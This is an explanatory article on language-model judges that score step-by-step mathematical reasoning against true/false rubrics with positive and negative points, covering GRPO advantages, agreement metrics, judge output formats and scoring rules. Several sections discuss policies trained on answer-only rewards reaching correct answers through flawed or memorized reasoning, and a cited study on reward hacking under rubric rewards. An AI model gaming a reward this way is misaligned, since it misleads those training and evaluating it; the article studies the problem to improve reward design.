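# Language models as judges of step-by-step reasoning: true/false criteria, positive and negative points, and how reliable the scores are

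## What is a rubric judge, and why would anyone score the steps as well as the answer?

A rubric judge is a language model that reads a worked solution and decides whether each statement on a list is true of it. Each statement carries points, some of them negative, and developers can use the total as a reward when they train another model to reason. They score the steps as well as the answer because a reward that depends only on the final answer gives full marks to a solution that gets there by a bad method. For example, a model simplifying 16/64 might strike out the 6 on top and the 6 underneath and write 1/4. The answer is right, but the same method would wrongly turn 36/64 into 3/4.

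*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses that fraction as an illustration and also gives a real example. The problem is to find every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation, and the correct answer is f(n) = n, g(n) = 1. The model tried two pairs that failed. It then tried the right pair, though nothing in its working led there, and checked it only for n = 1. It declared this pair the only solution after an argument that wrongly took f(f(n)) to be n² instead of n. The answer-only scoring used as the baseline in the paper's experiments gives this response 1.0, the same score as a complete proof.

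### What outcome reward pays for

Models that solve hard problems usually write out their working, called chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers improve it largely through reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes several solutions to a problem, and a scoring procedure gives each solution a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make text like the high-scoring solutions more likely.

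The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct answer and 0 if it does not (some set-ups give −1 for a wrong answer). A short program can make the comparison. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* explains that a fixed rule like this is harder to exploit than a neural network that estimates quality, so developers can train for longer with less risk of the run going wrong. But an outcome reward ignores the chain of thought. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that different lines of reasoning ending in the same answer get the same reward, and that training can drift toward shortcuts.

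How often a correct answer hides bad reasoning varies a lot with the problems and with who checks the reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) puts the share at 20–40% of correct solutions across several models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 26.28% for one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, as checked by Claude. The share is much higher on Olympiad problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues, who found fully correct reasoning in only 12.5% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o1.

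These models are now old, and stronger ones do better. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions because their own small model had only ever got them right by faulty reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. The problem probably persists. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of model judges read 1,920 solutions that Nemotron 3 Super wrote to the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and flagged 877 of them as having at least one real defect. That count includes solutions with wrong answers, and no mathematician confirmed the flags, so it is weak evidence of how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

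One reason to score the steps is that a model may recall a correct answer rather than derive it. Mang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they had their model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% where the model's written solution had jumped to the answer without a derivation, against 63% for other kinds of flawed solution. This suggests memorization, though Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. If so, rewarding only the final answer strengthens recall, which doesn't help on new problems, as readily as it strengthens reasoning.

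*FAPO*, however, finds that flawed solutions with correct answers help the policy learn early in training, when it can produce little else, but harm it later by reinforcing unreliable habits. Heavily penalizing every flaw from the start may therefore not be a good idea.

### From three rewards to a training signal

A reward on its own does not tell the training algorithm much, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm, GRPO, that compares solutions to the same problem with one another. For solution *i* in a group, the signal (the "advantage") is

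A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If three solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training makes the first solution more likely and the third less likely, while the second does not contribute to the update.

If the same three solutions all end in the right answer, an outcome reward gives each of them 1. Every difference from the mean is then zero, and the group contributes no learning signal, a limitation that *VeriGate* (2026) describes. A scorer that reads the steps can still give the solutions different scores, which makes the problem useful for training again. However, it cannot direct credit to a particular step within plain GRPO. *VeriGate* notes that every step in a solution receives the same advantage, so training discourages the good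 steps in a bad solution along with the rest.

Dividing by the standard deviation is somewhat suspect when the rewards come from a fallible judge. Rewards of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.57 become +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, so a gap of 0.03, which a single mistaken verdict might produce, pushes the policy about as hard as the large differences in the first example. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to the division because it weights questions unequally according to their difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a group of eight answers, seven right and one wrong, where dividing multiplies every advantage by about 3. In an evenly split group, where there is more to learn, it multiplies them by only 2. Some newer work, such as *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only subtracts the mean. Sheng and colleagues use an older algorithm,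 PPO, instead of GRPO because their policy also writes rubrics, in response to differing prompts that GRPO cannot group.

### Judges and the errors they make

A short program can compare two numbers, but it cannot tell whether a step in ordinary mathematical prose follows from the one before. For that, developers turn to a judge, a language model whose prompt contains the problem, the solution and instructions for marking. Papers also call it a verifier or a grader. Judges make mistakes, and two kinds matter. A false positive is a verdict of True on a statement that is false of the solution. A false negative is a verdict of False on a statement that is true of it. If the statement describes a flaw, a false positive charges a sound solution with an error and a false negative lets a real error through. (Mang and colleagues use "false positive" differently, for a solution with a correct answer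 and unsound reasoning.)

Suppose an expert and a judge both apply the statement "divides by a quantity without checking that it is not zero" to 100 solutions.

| | Judge: True | Judge: False |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: True (20 solutions) | 10 | 10 (false negatives) |
| Expert: False (80 solutions) | 5 (false positives) | 75 |

The two agree on 85 solutions, but a judge that always answered False would agree on 80. Because most flaws are absent from most solutions, a judge can have high plain accuracy without detecting any flaws, so researchers use other measures.

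Precision is the share of the judge's True verdicts that are right, here 10 of 15, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the truly flawed solutions that the judge caught, here 10 of 20, or 0.50. The F1 score, here 0.57, is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either one is low. The same calculation for the False verdicts gives 0.91. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.74, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The lazy judge gets 0 on True and 0.89 on False, for a macro F1 of 0.44.

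A strong model can be right about most of the steps it flags as faulty and still miss many others. Wang and colleagues tested judges on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 competition solutions in which people had marked the faulty steps. Of the steps Claude Opus 4.6 flagged, 81.7% were faulty (its precision), but it flagged only 62.5% of all the faulty steps (its recall).

Cohen's kappa approaches the lazy judge from another direction, by asking how much agreement two graders would reach by luck. In the table the expert says True 20% of the time and the judge 15%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would both say True in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases and both say False in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, which makes 71% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

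κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The lazy judge scores exactly 0.

### Step scores, overall marks and lists of criteria

There are three common ways to score a piece of reasoning. The first is a process reward model, a network that developers train specifically to score each step. It should give a low score to the step in the functional-equation solution above where the right pair appears without justification. Training one usually takes a lot of human labelling, and Sheng and colleagues add that a fixed network doesn't keep up as the policy's way of reasoning changes. The second way is to ask a general judge for one overall mark, say from 1 to 10. This is easy and needs no special training, but a mark of 4 doesn't show what went wrong.

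The third is the rubric, a list of criteria that the judge decides one by one. For the same solution, the list might include "derives the candidate functions from the equation" (False) and "concludes a general claim from a single checked case" (True, which loses points). Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such true-or-false items atomic, since the judge decides only whether each one holds, not to what degree. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, observe that outcome reward is a rubric with a single criterion, "the answer is correct", and a weight of 1.

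Mang and colleagues compared three ways to detect correct answers with faulty reasoning in mathematics. A process reward model reached an F1 of 0.38, a small general-purpose judge given a description of typical failures reached 0.55, and a judge given a rubric written for the specific problem reached 0.69. But the rubric judge had also been trained on scores from a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mang and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the rubric. The judge also used the criteria to give a single mark from 0 to 10, rather than adding up true-or-false verdicts. The result is therefore decent evidence for problem-specific criteria but little evidence about adding up points.

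Gunjal and colleagues tested this summing on medical questions. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model under different rewards and scored it on a sample of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The model scored 0.249 when the reward was a single 1–10 mark, at best 0.298 when a program summed separate verdicts with fixed weights, and 0.319 when the judge saw the whole list of criteria and gave one overall mark. On a science test, the summed version did no better than the single mark. So the list helped in medicine, but it helped more when the judge weighed the criteria itself than when a program summed the verdicts. The advantage of summing is that a person can inspect and dispute each verdict, and knows exactly how much it counted.

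### From exam marking to reasoning

Rubrics come from education, where Chen and colleagues trace the distinction between holistic marking (one overall grade) and analytic marking (a separate score for each quality). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) starts the machine-learning history with Constitutional AI in 2022, which used written principles to guide a model's feedback on other models' output. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, came close to the present format. A grader model estimated the probability that propositions such as "contains a short apology" were true of a reply, and a weighted sum of the estimates went into the training reward. HealthBench followed in May 2025, with 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 medical dialogues, and in July *Rubrics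 as Rewards* turned similar lists into a reward for training in medicine and science. By October researchers were applying criteria to the reasoning itself. Mang and colleagues did this for mathematics, and *AutoRubric* (2025) had a judge check a reasoning process against a list of required steps, one point each. In November, *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) separated criteria for facts from criteria for process but used the process criteria only when the factual ones failed, so a solution with correct intermediate and final answers was not penalized for bad reasoning. In February 2026 Sheng and colleagues published RLCER, in which the policy writes the criteria for its own reasoning, with positive points for merits and negative points for flaws, and a separate judge, kept fixed during training, decides which criteria hold.

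## What does the judge receive, and what must it return?

In RLCER, the judge receives a problem, a written solution and a list of criteria. It returns a row of True and False values followed by a number, with no reasons and no labels linking values to criteria. This keeps the output short and easy for a program to read, but makes it very hard to spot a correct verdict in the wrong place.

### The prompt, part by part

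Sheng and colleagues' published prompt first tells the judge that it is an expert in evaluating students' answers to mathematics problems. It then supplies the question, the student's step-by-step response and the rubric. Each criterion in the rubric has a point value and a category, which is the aspect of reasoning it covers. In a separate prompt, they ask the policy to write 5 to 15 criteria at a time, with merits worth 1 to 5 points and flaws worth −1 to −5. The categories are planning, self-checking, clarity, focus, and anything specific to the question.

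A separate program compares final answers, so the judge assesses only the working and does not receive the correct answer. The policy may write up to 12,288 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the judge must read all of them before it decides anything.

The judge then goes through the criteria in the given order. It marks a criterion True if the response has the merit described or, for a criterion with negative points, the flaw described. It must assess each criterion separately, give no partial credit and use no knowledge from outside the question, the response and the rubric. Finally, it adds up the points of every criterion it marked True.

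The prompt bans partial credit but has no rule for a solution that meets only part of a criterion, and many criteria contain several requirements. One of RLCER's own examples requires a hierarchical layout, a count for every set of digits and a justification for each exclusion, and a solution might manage only two of the three. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), where one model writes yes/no criteria and a fixed judge applies them, a partial match counts as "no". Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, likewise tell their judges that a statement with several parts is met only if every part is, although a response need not cover every example that follows a "such as". Under this rule, a solution gets no credit for a merit it only partly has and no penalty for a flaw it only partly has.

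The ban on outside knowledge is odder, because a judge cannot decide whether a solution misuses the permutation formula without knowing something about permutations, and none of the three inputs supplies that. The ban is presumably meant to stop the judge from adding its own requirements. It makes more sense when the criteria contain the necessary facts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires each criterion to state the facts, values or conditions that the judge will need.

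Yang and colleagues tested their rubrics with several judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, ranked 63.4% of pairs correctly with ordinary generated rubrics and 71.5% with theirs. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 73.2% to 79.9%. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini gained more because a weak judge needs less knowledge of its own when the criteria are self-contained. That is plausible, but their method also adds missing checks and tightens vague ones, and those changes could explain the larger gain.

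The judge must return a single object in JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably. The object's "judgement" field holds the list of true-or-false values, and its "final_score" field holds the total. Sheng and colleagues forbid any other text. The prompt spells the values True and False, but JSON allows only lower-case true and false, so a strict parser would reject output that copied the prompt's spelling.

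The judge is Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, which Sheng and colleagues trained to imitate the verdicts of a stronger ByteDance model, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking (a method called distillation). They found that models of this size, even the standard post-trained Qwen3-8B, could not always follow the required format when writing rubrics and solutions. So they first fine-tuned the policy on correctly formatted examples, and they rewarded it for well-formed rubrics. They also fine-tuned the judge, but they do not report how often its output is still unreadable, how often it agrees with its teacher, or how often it is right.

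### A list without labels

The case study in the RLCER paper uses a counting problem. The digits of the year 2013 are four consecutive numbers in some order; how many later years before 10000 have this property? The answer is 149. The policy answered 131 because it left out years starting with 3 in one set of digits and years starting with 3 or 4 in another. It then wrote five criteria, shortened below. The paper gives no verdicts, so those in both columns are invented.

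| | Criterion | Points | Invented verdicts | The same list, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the digit sets, the leading-zero rule and the year limits before counting | 3 | True | True |
| 2 | Lays out each digit set with its count and the reasons for exclusions | 3 | True | True |
| 3 | Saves work by first finding the sets whose smallest number is above 2013 | 3 | False | True |
| 4 | Fails to double-check edge cases such as leading zeros | −4 | False | False |
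| 5 | Lists small sets by hand instead of using the permutation formula | −2 | True | False |
| | **Total** | | **4** | **9** |

With the first set of verdicts, the solution earns 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. If the judge reaches the same five conclusions but writes the first value twice and stops after five values, every later verdict moves down one place and the last is dropped. The list becomes True, True, True, False, False, which earns 9, the highest possible score. The score now includes points for a merit the solution lacks and omits the penalty for a flaw it has, even though the judge interpreted every criterion correctly.

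A length check would not catch this, since the shifted list also has five values. All 32 possible lists of five true-or-false values would pass.

RLCER rescales each total to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest totals the criteria allow. If all five criteria count, those are −6 and 9, so the correct list gives (4 + 6) / 15 = 0.67 and the shifted list gives 1. The rest of the reward adds 1 for a correct final answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, so a wrong solution gets at most 0 and a correct one at least 1, whatever the judge writes. But a shifted list can still change the ranking among solutions that are all correct or all wrong, which the rubric is meant to separate.

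Sheng and colleagues mention the order of the list three times in the prompt. This is a sensible precaution, but the program that reads the output still can't check that the judge followed the order. The judge writes its values one after another, and an output like "true, true, false" doesn't mark which criterion each value belongs to. The judge is presumably more likely to lose its place with fifteen criteria than with five.

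### Who adds up the points

The judge also returns a total, but RLCER doesn't really need it. The reward counts only the criteria that pass a filter, which keeps those whose verdicts correlate with correct final answers, so the program can't calculate the reward from the total and needs the separate verdicts. For example, if the filter keeps only criteria 1 and 3 from the table, the correct list has a total of 4 but gets 3 of a possible 6 points, for a reward of 0.5.

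Even without a filter, it would be better to let code compute the total, since code doesn't make addition mistakes and the verdicts are already available. A total also loses information. The 32 possible lists in the example produce only 14 different totals. A solution with no merits and no flaws scores 0, and so does a solution with two of the merits and both flaws.

This also happens with real judges. In an example from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-14B marks an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria. It gave 3, 3 and 4 when the criteria were presented one at a time, and 4, 2 and 4 when they were presented together. Two of the three marks changed, but the total was 10 both times. On a set of answers to scientific questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same total under both procedures for 21% of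 the answers, but the same mark on every criterion for only 12%. These were graded marks on answers from other fields, so the rates would differ for true-or-false verdicts on mathematics, but errors in opposite directions would still cancel in a sum.

The judge's total is still useful as a check. If the judge writes 4 beside a list that adds up to 9, the program can detect the mismatch and ask again. But the check misses many errors. If the judge computes its total from the shifted list, it will write 9, which matches the list. If it swaps its verdicts on criteria 2 and 3, the total will still be 4, because both criteria are worth 3 points.

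In one variant in the same paper on interference, the model reasons privately and then prints a single line with every mark and the sum, in the form "4+3+5=12". This makes the alarm more informative, because a program can then distinguish an addition error from an odd set of marks. Neither the paper nor Sheng and colleagues give a rate for such errors, so it is unclear how often a judge decides every criterion correctly but reports the wrong total.

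### Labels, and one criterion at a time

Labeling each verdict helps keep it from being assigned to the wrong criterion. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, every criterion has an ID number, and the judge returns one entry per criterion with the ID, a brief reason and a "yes" or "no". The prompt forbids the judge to skip, repeat or change an ID. These rules seem to respond to past errors, although the paper doesn't describe any.

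Labels would let the program detect the mistake in the earlier example. If the judge entered criterion 1 twice and stopped after five entries, the program would find two entries with ID 1 and none with ID 5. A judge can still put its verdict on criterion 3 under ID 4, but it would have to put the wrong reason there too, which a person reading the output could notice.

The judge in the paper on interference writes a numbered heading for each criterion, then an analysis, then "Met" or "Not Met". For true-or-false criteria, it finishes with a list of the numbers of the criteria that were met. Each verdict therefore appears twice, and a program could reject any output in which the two versions differ, though the paper does not mention such a check.

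Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by sending the judge one criterion per call. The reply contains only one verdict, and the program knows which criterion it sent. The disadvantage is that this takes more calls, and each must include the whole solution again. In RLCER, the policy writes eight solutions to each problem and a rubric for each solution, and the filter needs every criterion judged on all eight solutions. That comes to 64 calls per problem if the judge takes a whole rubric at a time. With 5 to 15 criteria per rubric, judging one criterion per call would take 320 to 960.

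Plesner and colleagues use both approaches. They send the strong reference models one criterion per call and ask for an explanation. They send the cheaper judges that supply the training reward up to three criteria per call and ask for a bare ordered list, much like RLCER's, leaving out explanations to keep the output short. On a sample of medical tasks with 11.6 criteria each, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 115 tokens per criterion in the long format, while Gemma 4 26B wrote about 8 in the short one. The two models also differed in how much they reasoned, so the format does not account for the whole gap. The limit of three criteria is a reasonable compromise because a judge that loses track of the order can get at most three verdicts wrong as a result.

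| Design | Criteria per call | Written reason | What ties a verdict to its criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | whole rubric (5–15) | none in the output | position in the list |
| Plesner and colleagues, training judges | up to 3 | none in the output | position in the list |
| Plesner and colleagues, reference judges | 1 | before the verdict | the call itself |
| *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* | whole rubric | before the verdict | ID number |
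| *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* | whole rubric | before the verdict | numbered heading |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 | before the verdict | the call itself |

### Reasons before verdicts

When these designs include a reason, it comes before the verdict. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. Putting the reason first therefore lets the verdict take account of it, whereas a reason written afterwards can only defend a decision already made. Yang and colleagues explicitly forbid the judge to give even a provisional verdict before its analysis.

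To decide whether a solution fails to double-check its edge cases, a judge would ideally find the edge cases, look for the checks and note what is missing. RLCER's output is a bare list with a single true or false for each criterion, so the judge has no room to write out those steps.

However, a judge that outputs no reasons may still have reasoned. Sheng and colleagues restrict only the final output to JSON, so a judge can write a chain of thought first. The judge's teacher, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, does this. The paper doesn't say whether the 4-billion-parameter copy also learned to reason first or learned only to produce the list. This matters because the list could either summarize an analysis that wasn't kept or come from a small model that reads up to 12,288 tokens of mathematics and decides each criterion without writing out any reasoning.

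None of the five papers directly tests the effect of written reasons by giving the same judge the same criteria with and without them and changing nothing else. Two pieces of indirect evidence support different conclusions.

Plesner and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in both of their formats on medical conversations. When it graded three criteria at a time and returned bare lists of verdicts, it matched its own one-at-a-time verdicts with explanations on 95.5% of criteria. The comparison mixes three changes, because the bare lists also came with a lower setting for private reasoning. Even when the format stayed the same, the model's consistency over repeated gradings with bare lists was 97.5%. For a strong model with short lists, then, dropping the explanation seems to change few verdicts. Frequent misplacement is also unlikely in that setting, because shifted lists would have lowered the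 agreement. The result is weak evidence about a much smaller judge with up to fifteen criteria.

The other evidence that written reasons affect verdicts comes from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The method trains a judge so that its analysis of each criterion, written with the whole rubric in view, resembles what it would write if it saw that criterion alone. This target applies only to the words of the analysis, and a second term in the training objective keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what they would otherwise have been. On medical conversations, the agreement between Qwen3-8B's whole-rubric verdicts and its one-at-a-time verdicts still rose from 81.9% to 87.4%. The natural explanation is that the verdicts changed because the reasons did, but the same network produces both, so training it on the reasons could have changed the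 verdicts directly.

### How often the output is unusable

Plesner and colleagues come closest to measuring format failures. They tested 52 models as judges with lists of up to three criteria and recorded the share of criteria each model left unanswered after three attempts. The share was zero for most models, but it was 8.2% for Qwen3 8B, 12.7% for Nemotron Nano 9B and 21.8% for a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. One large reasoning model, a version of Qwen3 235B, left 99.1% unanswered and produced only one usable verdict.

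The causes are not given, but the failure rates are consistent with a program that discards a whole list whenever it cannot read it. The rates would fit a test set of 110 criteria, with three criteria per call. On that set, 8.2% is nine criteria, or three full calls. Three other models failed on 2.7%, which is three criteria, or one call. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the failures, because some small models had none.

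A model can also lose its output format during training. In the interference paper, removing the part of the training objective that protects verdicts and formatting made the judge stop producing structured output within tens of training steps. RLCER's judge avoids this problem because it stays fixed while the policy trains.

These figures cover outputs that a program could not use. None of the papers reports how often a judge makes the more worrying error of returning a list of the right length with verdicts in the wrong positions. Their accuracy figures cannot distinguish this error from poor judgement. For example, LFM2 24B, the worst of the 52 models, agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 50.9% of criteria. It may have misunderstood the criteria, or it may have understood some of them and put the answers in the wrong positions.

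### What a parser can check

A program can check that output in RLCER's format is valid JSON, that the list has as many values as the rubric has criteria, that every value is true or false, and that the stated total matches the program's own sum. If the entries are labelled with IDs, the program can also check that each ID appears exactly once and restore the order if the judge has changed it.

Some of these checks become unnecessary if the software that runs the judge prevents the errors. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* restricts the judge's output to the required JSON format. This improves only the form of the answer. A judge that has stopped following the rubric will still return a well-formed answer, whereas without the constraint its output might have been visibly malformed.

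The program also needs a rule for output that fails the checks. Plesner and colleagues allow three attempts; Sheng and colleagues do not describe their rule. If the program treats every missing verdict as False, a bad solution that makes the judge's output unreadable can score higher than one with readable verdicts. In the five-criterion example, a solution with no readable verdicts gets a total of 0 and a rescaled score of 0.40, while a solution with one merit and both flaws gets −3 points and a score of 0.20. Asking the judge again, or leaving the solution out of the update, avoids this problem.

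A parser cannot check a verdict against the solution. It cannot check whether the reason under ID 4 concerns criterion 4, whether the step quoted in the reason exists, or whether the reason supports the verdict that follows it. A judge that returned True, True, False, False, False with a total of 6 for every solution would pass every check on RLCER's format. Detecting this would require comparing verdicts across solutions. RLCER's filter makes one such comparison when it drops any criterion whose verdict is the same for all eight solutions to a problem.

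## What do negative points mean, and do judges read them correctly?

A criterion with negative points describes a flaw, and the judge should mark it True when the solution has that flaw. The verdict depends only on whether the statement is true. A True verdict raises the score if the points are positive and lowers it if they are negative, while a False verdict leaves it unchanged.

| Case | Correct verdict | Points added |
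|---|---|---|
| Merit worth 3, present | True | +3 |
| Merit worth 3, absent | False | 0 |
| Flaw worth −4, present | True | −4 |
| Flaw worth −4, absent | False | 0 |

The best possible solution therefore gets True on every merit and False on every flaw. Judges can easily get this wrong, because True usually means a pass. A judge that mistakenly marks whether the solution did well on each item will give a careful solution True on "fails to double-check edge cases", and the program will subtract 4 points.

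In the five-criterion example about the digits of 2013, a solution with all three merits and neither flaw should score 9. If the judge reverses its verdicts on the two flaws, that solution scores 3, and a solution with all three merits and both flaws scores 9.

### Telling the judge what True means

HealthBench's grader prompt, which Plesner and colleagues reuse for their reference judges, has explicit instructions for criteria that describe something undesirable and have negative points. The grader must decide only whether the response fits the description, regardless of its overall quality, so a response that avoids the undesirable behavior gets false.

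*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prompt for a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions. In one of its examples, a user who lost a job for no reason asks what to do, and the assistant suggests collecting evidence and consulting labor arbitration or a lawyer. The criterion is that the response gives clearly wrong or misleading legal information. The advice is sound, so the correct verdict is false. In another example, the criterion is that the wording is verbose, so a concise response is marked false.

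Sheng and colleagues define True for both kinds of criterion and state the points that follow, but they give no example. They also show the judge the points. In *RuACT* (2026), the judge never sees the weights, which a program applies afterwards. The judge then only has to decide a question of fact, at least when the criterion is worded neutrally. For example, *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, includes the criterion "The response discusses IRC Section 355", which describes a flaw if that section of the US tax code is irrelevant to the question. A judge that cannot see the minus sign has little reason to treat True as a pass here. Hiding the sign helps less with "gives misleading information", because the wording already makes clear that this is a flaw.

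*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses separate prompts for merits and flaws. The flaw prompt calls the flaw a "pitfall" and asks the judge to answer PRESENT if the response commits it. "Present" seems safer than "met" or "satisfied" because few readers would take the presence of a pitfall as a success.

### Awkward wordings

The rule is harder to apply when a flaw is something missing or a merit is something avoided. RLCER's example has one of each.

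| Criterion (shortened) | Points | What the solution does | Correct verdict | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to check edge cases | −4 | Checks them | False | 0 |
| Fails to check edge cases | −4 | Never checks them | True | −4 |
| Avoids recounting | +3 | Counts each set once | True | +3 |
| Avoids recounting | +3 | Counts the same set twice | False | 0 |

If a criterion is worded "fails to check", an answer of False means the solution did check, so the judge has to work through two negatives. An answer of True is also hard for the judge to support with a quotation, because the evidence is the absence of a check. The pitfall prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* handles this case by counting the pitfall as PRESENT when a required element is missing.

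A criterion such as "avoids recounting" gives points for an absence. *RuACT* gives the judge an example: if the response is "Apples are red", then "Does not mention strawberries" is PRESENT. A solution can earn these points by doing almost nothing, since a one-line guess also avoids recounting. RLCER's full criterion partly prevents this by requiring the solution to sort the digit sets first. *RuACT* marks every criterion NOT_PRESENT when a response has no usable answer, so an empty response cannot earn these points, but it also receives no penalties.

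Flaws with several parts are harder to judge. Suppose the flaw is "fails to state the domain and check the endpoints", and a solution states the domain but ignores the endpoints. A judge could answer True because the solution didn't do both things, or False because it did one of them. The instruction that every part of a criterion must hold does not settle which reading is right. RLCER's edge-case criterion has a related problem. Its full wording penalizes failing to validate edge cases "via secondary checklist reviews", so a judge who reads it literally would find the flaw in a solution that validates them thoroughly without a checklist.

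*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests that judges can be quite insensitive to such differences in wording. The researchers sampled 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from Gemma and LLaMA, and used a small model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The judge should then have reversed every verdict, but it reversed only 16.8% of its verdicts on Gemma's responses and 32.2% of those on LLaMA's.

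The real error rate is probably lower than these figures, because a reversed criterion is not always the exact opposite of the original. "Recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor" are both false for a response that never mentions doctors. The test also reversed the meanings of the criteria rather than their points. But a judge that overlooks a "not" will misread "fails to check" even if the prompt explains negative points clearly.

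### From verdicts to a score

Let w_k be the points for criterion *k*, and let v_k be 1 if the verdict is True and 0 if it is False. Let P be the total of all the positive points and N the total size of all the negative points, so that P = 9 and N = 6 in the five-criterion example. The raw sum is

S = Σ w_k · v_k,

which can be anything from −N to P. This is the total that RLCER's judge returns. It is hard to compare across problems, because a score of 9 is perfect under one rubric and mediocre under another.

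HealthBench divides by the positive points:

HealthBench score = S / P.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public implementation of the test, scores an example response to a question from a diabetic patient who is nervous about starting insulin. The rubric gives 5, 7, 6 and 4 points for four merits, −8 for fabricating clinical information and −2 for an overly technical explanation. The response has all four merits and neither flaw, so it scores 22/22, or 1. If it had also fabricated something, it would have scored 14/22, or 0.64. A response with both flaws and no merits would score −10/22, or −0.45.

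A perfect response always gets 1 under this rule, but there is no fixed lowest score. Chen and colleagues use the same division for LexRubric, where an older legal model, Saul-7B-Instruct, averaged −0.02% on the hardest consultation questions. The rubric must contain at least one merit, or the rule divides by zero.

RLCER's rescaling to between 0 and 1 is called min–max scaling:

RLCER score = (S + N) / (P + N).

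Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that looks different. It gives a solution credit for each merit it has and each flaw it avoids, and divides by the sum of all the points with their signs removed:

score = (points for merits present + size of penalties avoided) / (P + N).

These last two rules are identical. The raw sum S is the merits present minus the penalties incurred. The penalties a solution avoids are worth N minus the penalties it incurs, so adding them to the merits present gives a numerator of S + N, as in RLCER.

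The solution in the earlier example had two merits worth 3 points each and the flaw worth −2, so its raw sum is 4. If avoided flaws also earn points, it gets 6 for its merits and 4 for avoiding the other flaw, for a total of 10 out of 15.

| Solution | Raw sum | HealthBench | RLCER; Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merits, no flaws | 9 | 1 | 15/15 = 1 |
| Two merits, the −2 flaw | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 10/15 = 0.67 |
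| No merits, no flaws | 0 | 0 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
| No merits, both flaws | −6 | −6/9 = −0.67 | 0 |

A solution that meets none of the criteria, positive or negative, scores 0 under HealthBench's rule and 0.40 under RLCER's. Both scores put it in the same place in the ranking, so 0.40 does not mean that the solution is 40% good.

### When the choice of rule matters

If every solution in a group is scored with the same rubric and the rubric score is the whole reward, the choice of scoring rule doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. Each rule multiplies the raw sum by a positive constant and may add another constant. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the multiplier. For example, raw sums of 9, 4 and −1 become 1, 0.44 and −0.11 under HealthBench's rule and 1, 0.67 and 0.33 under RLCER's. All three sets of scores give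 advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean keep the multiplier, so the best of these three solutions has an advantage of 5 with raw sums, 0.56 with HealthBench's rule and 0.33 with RLCER's.

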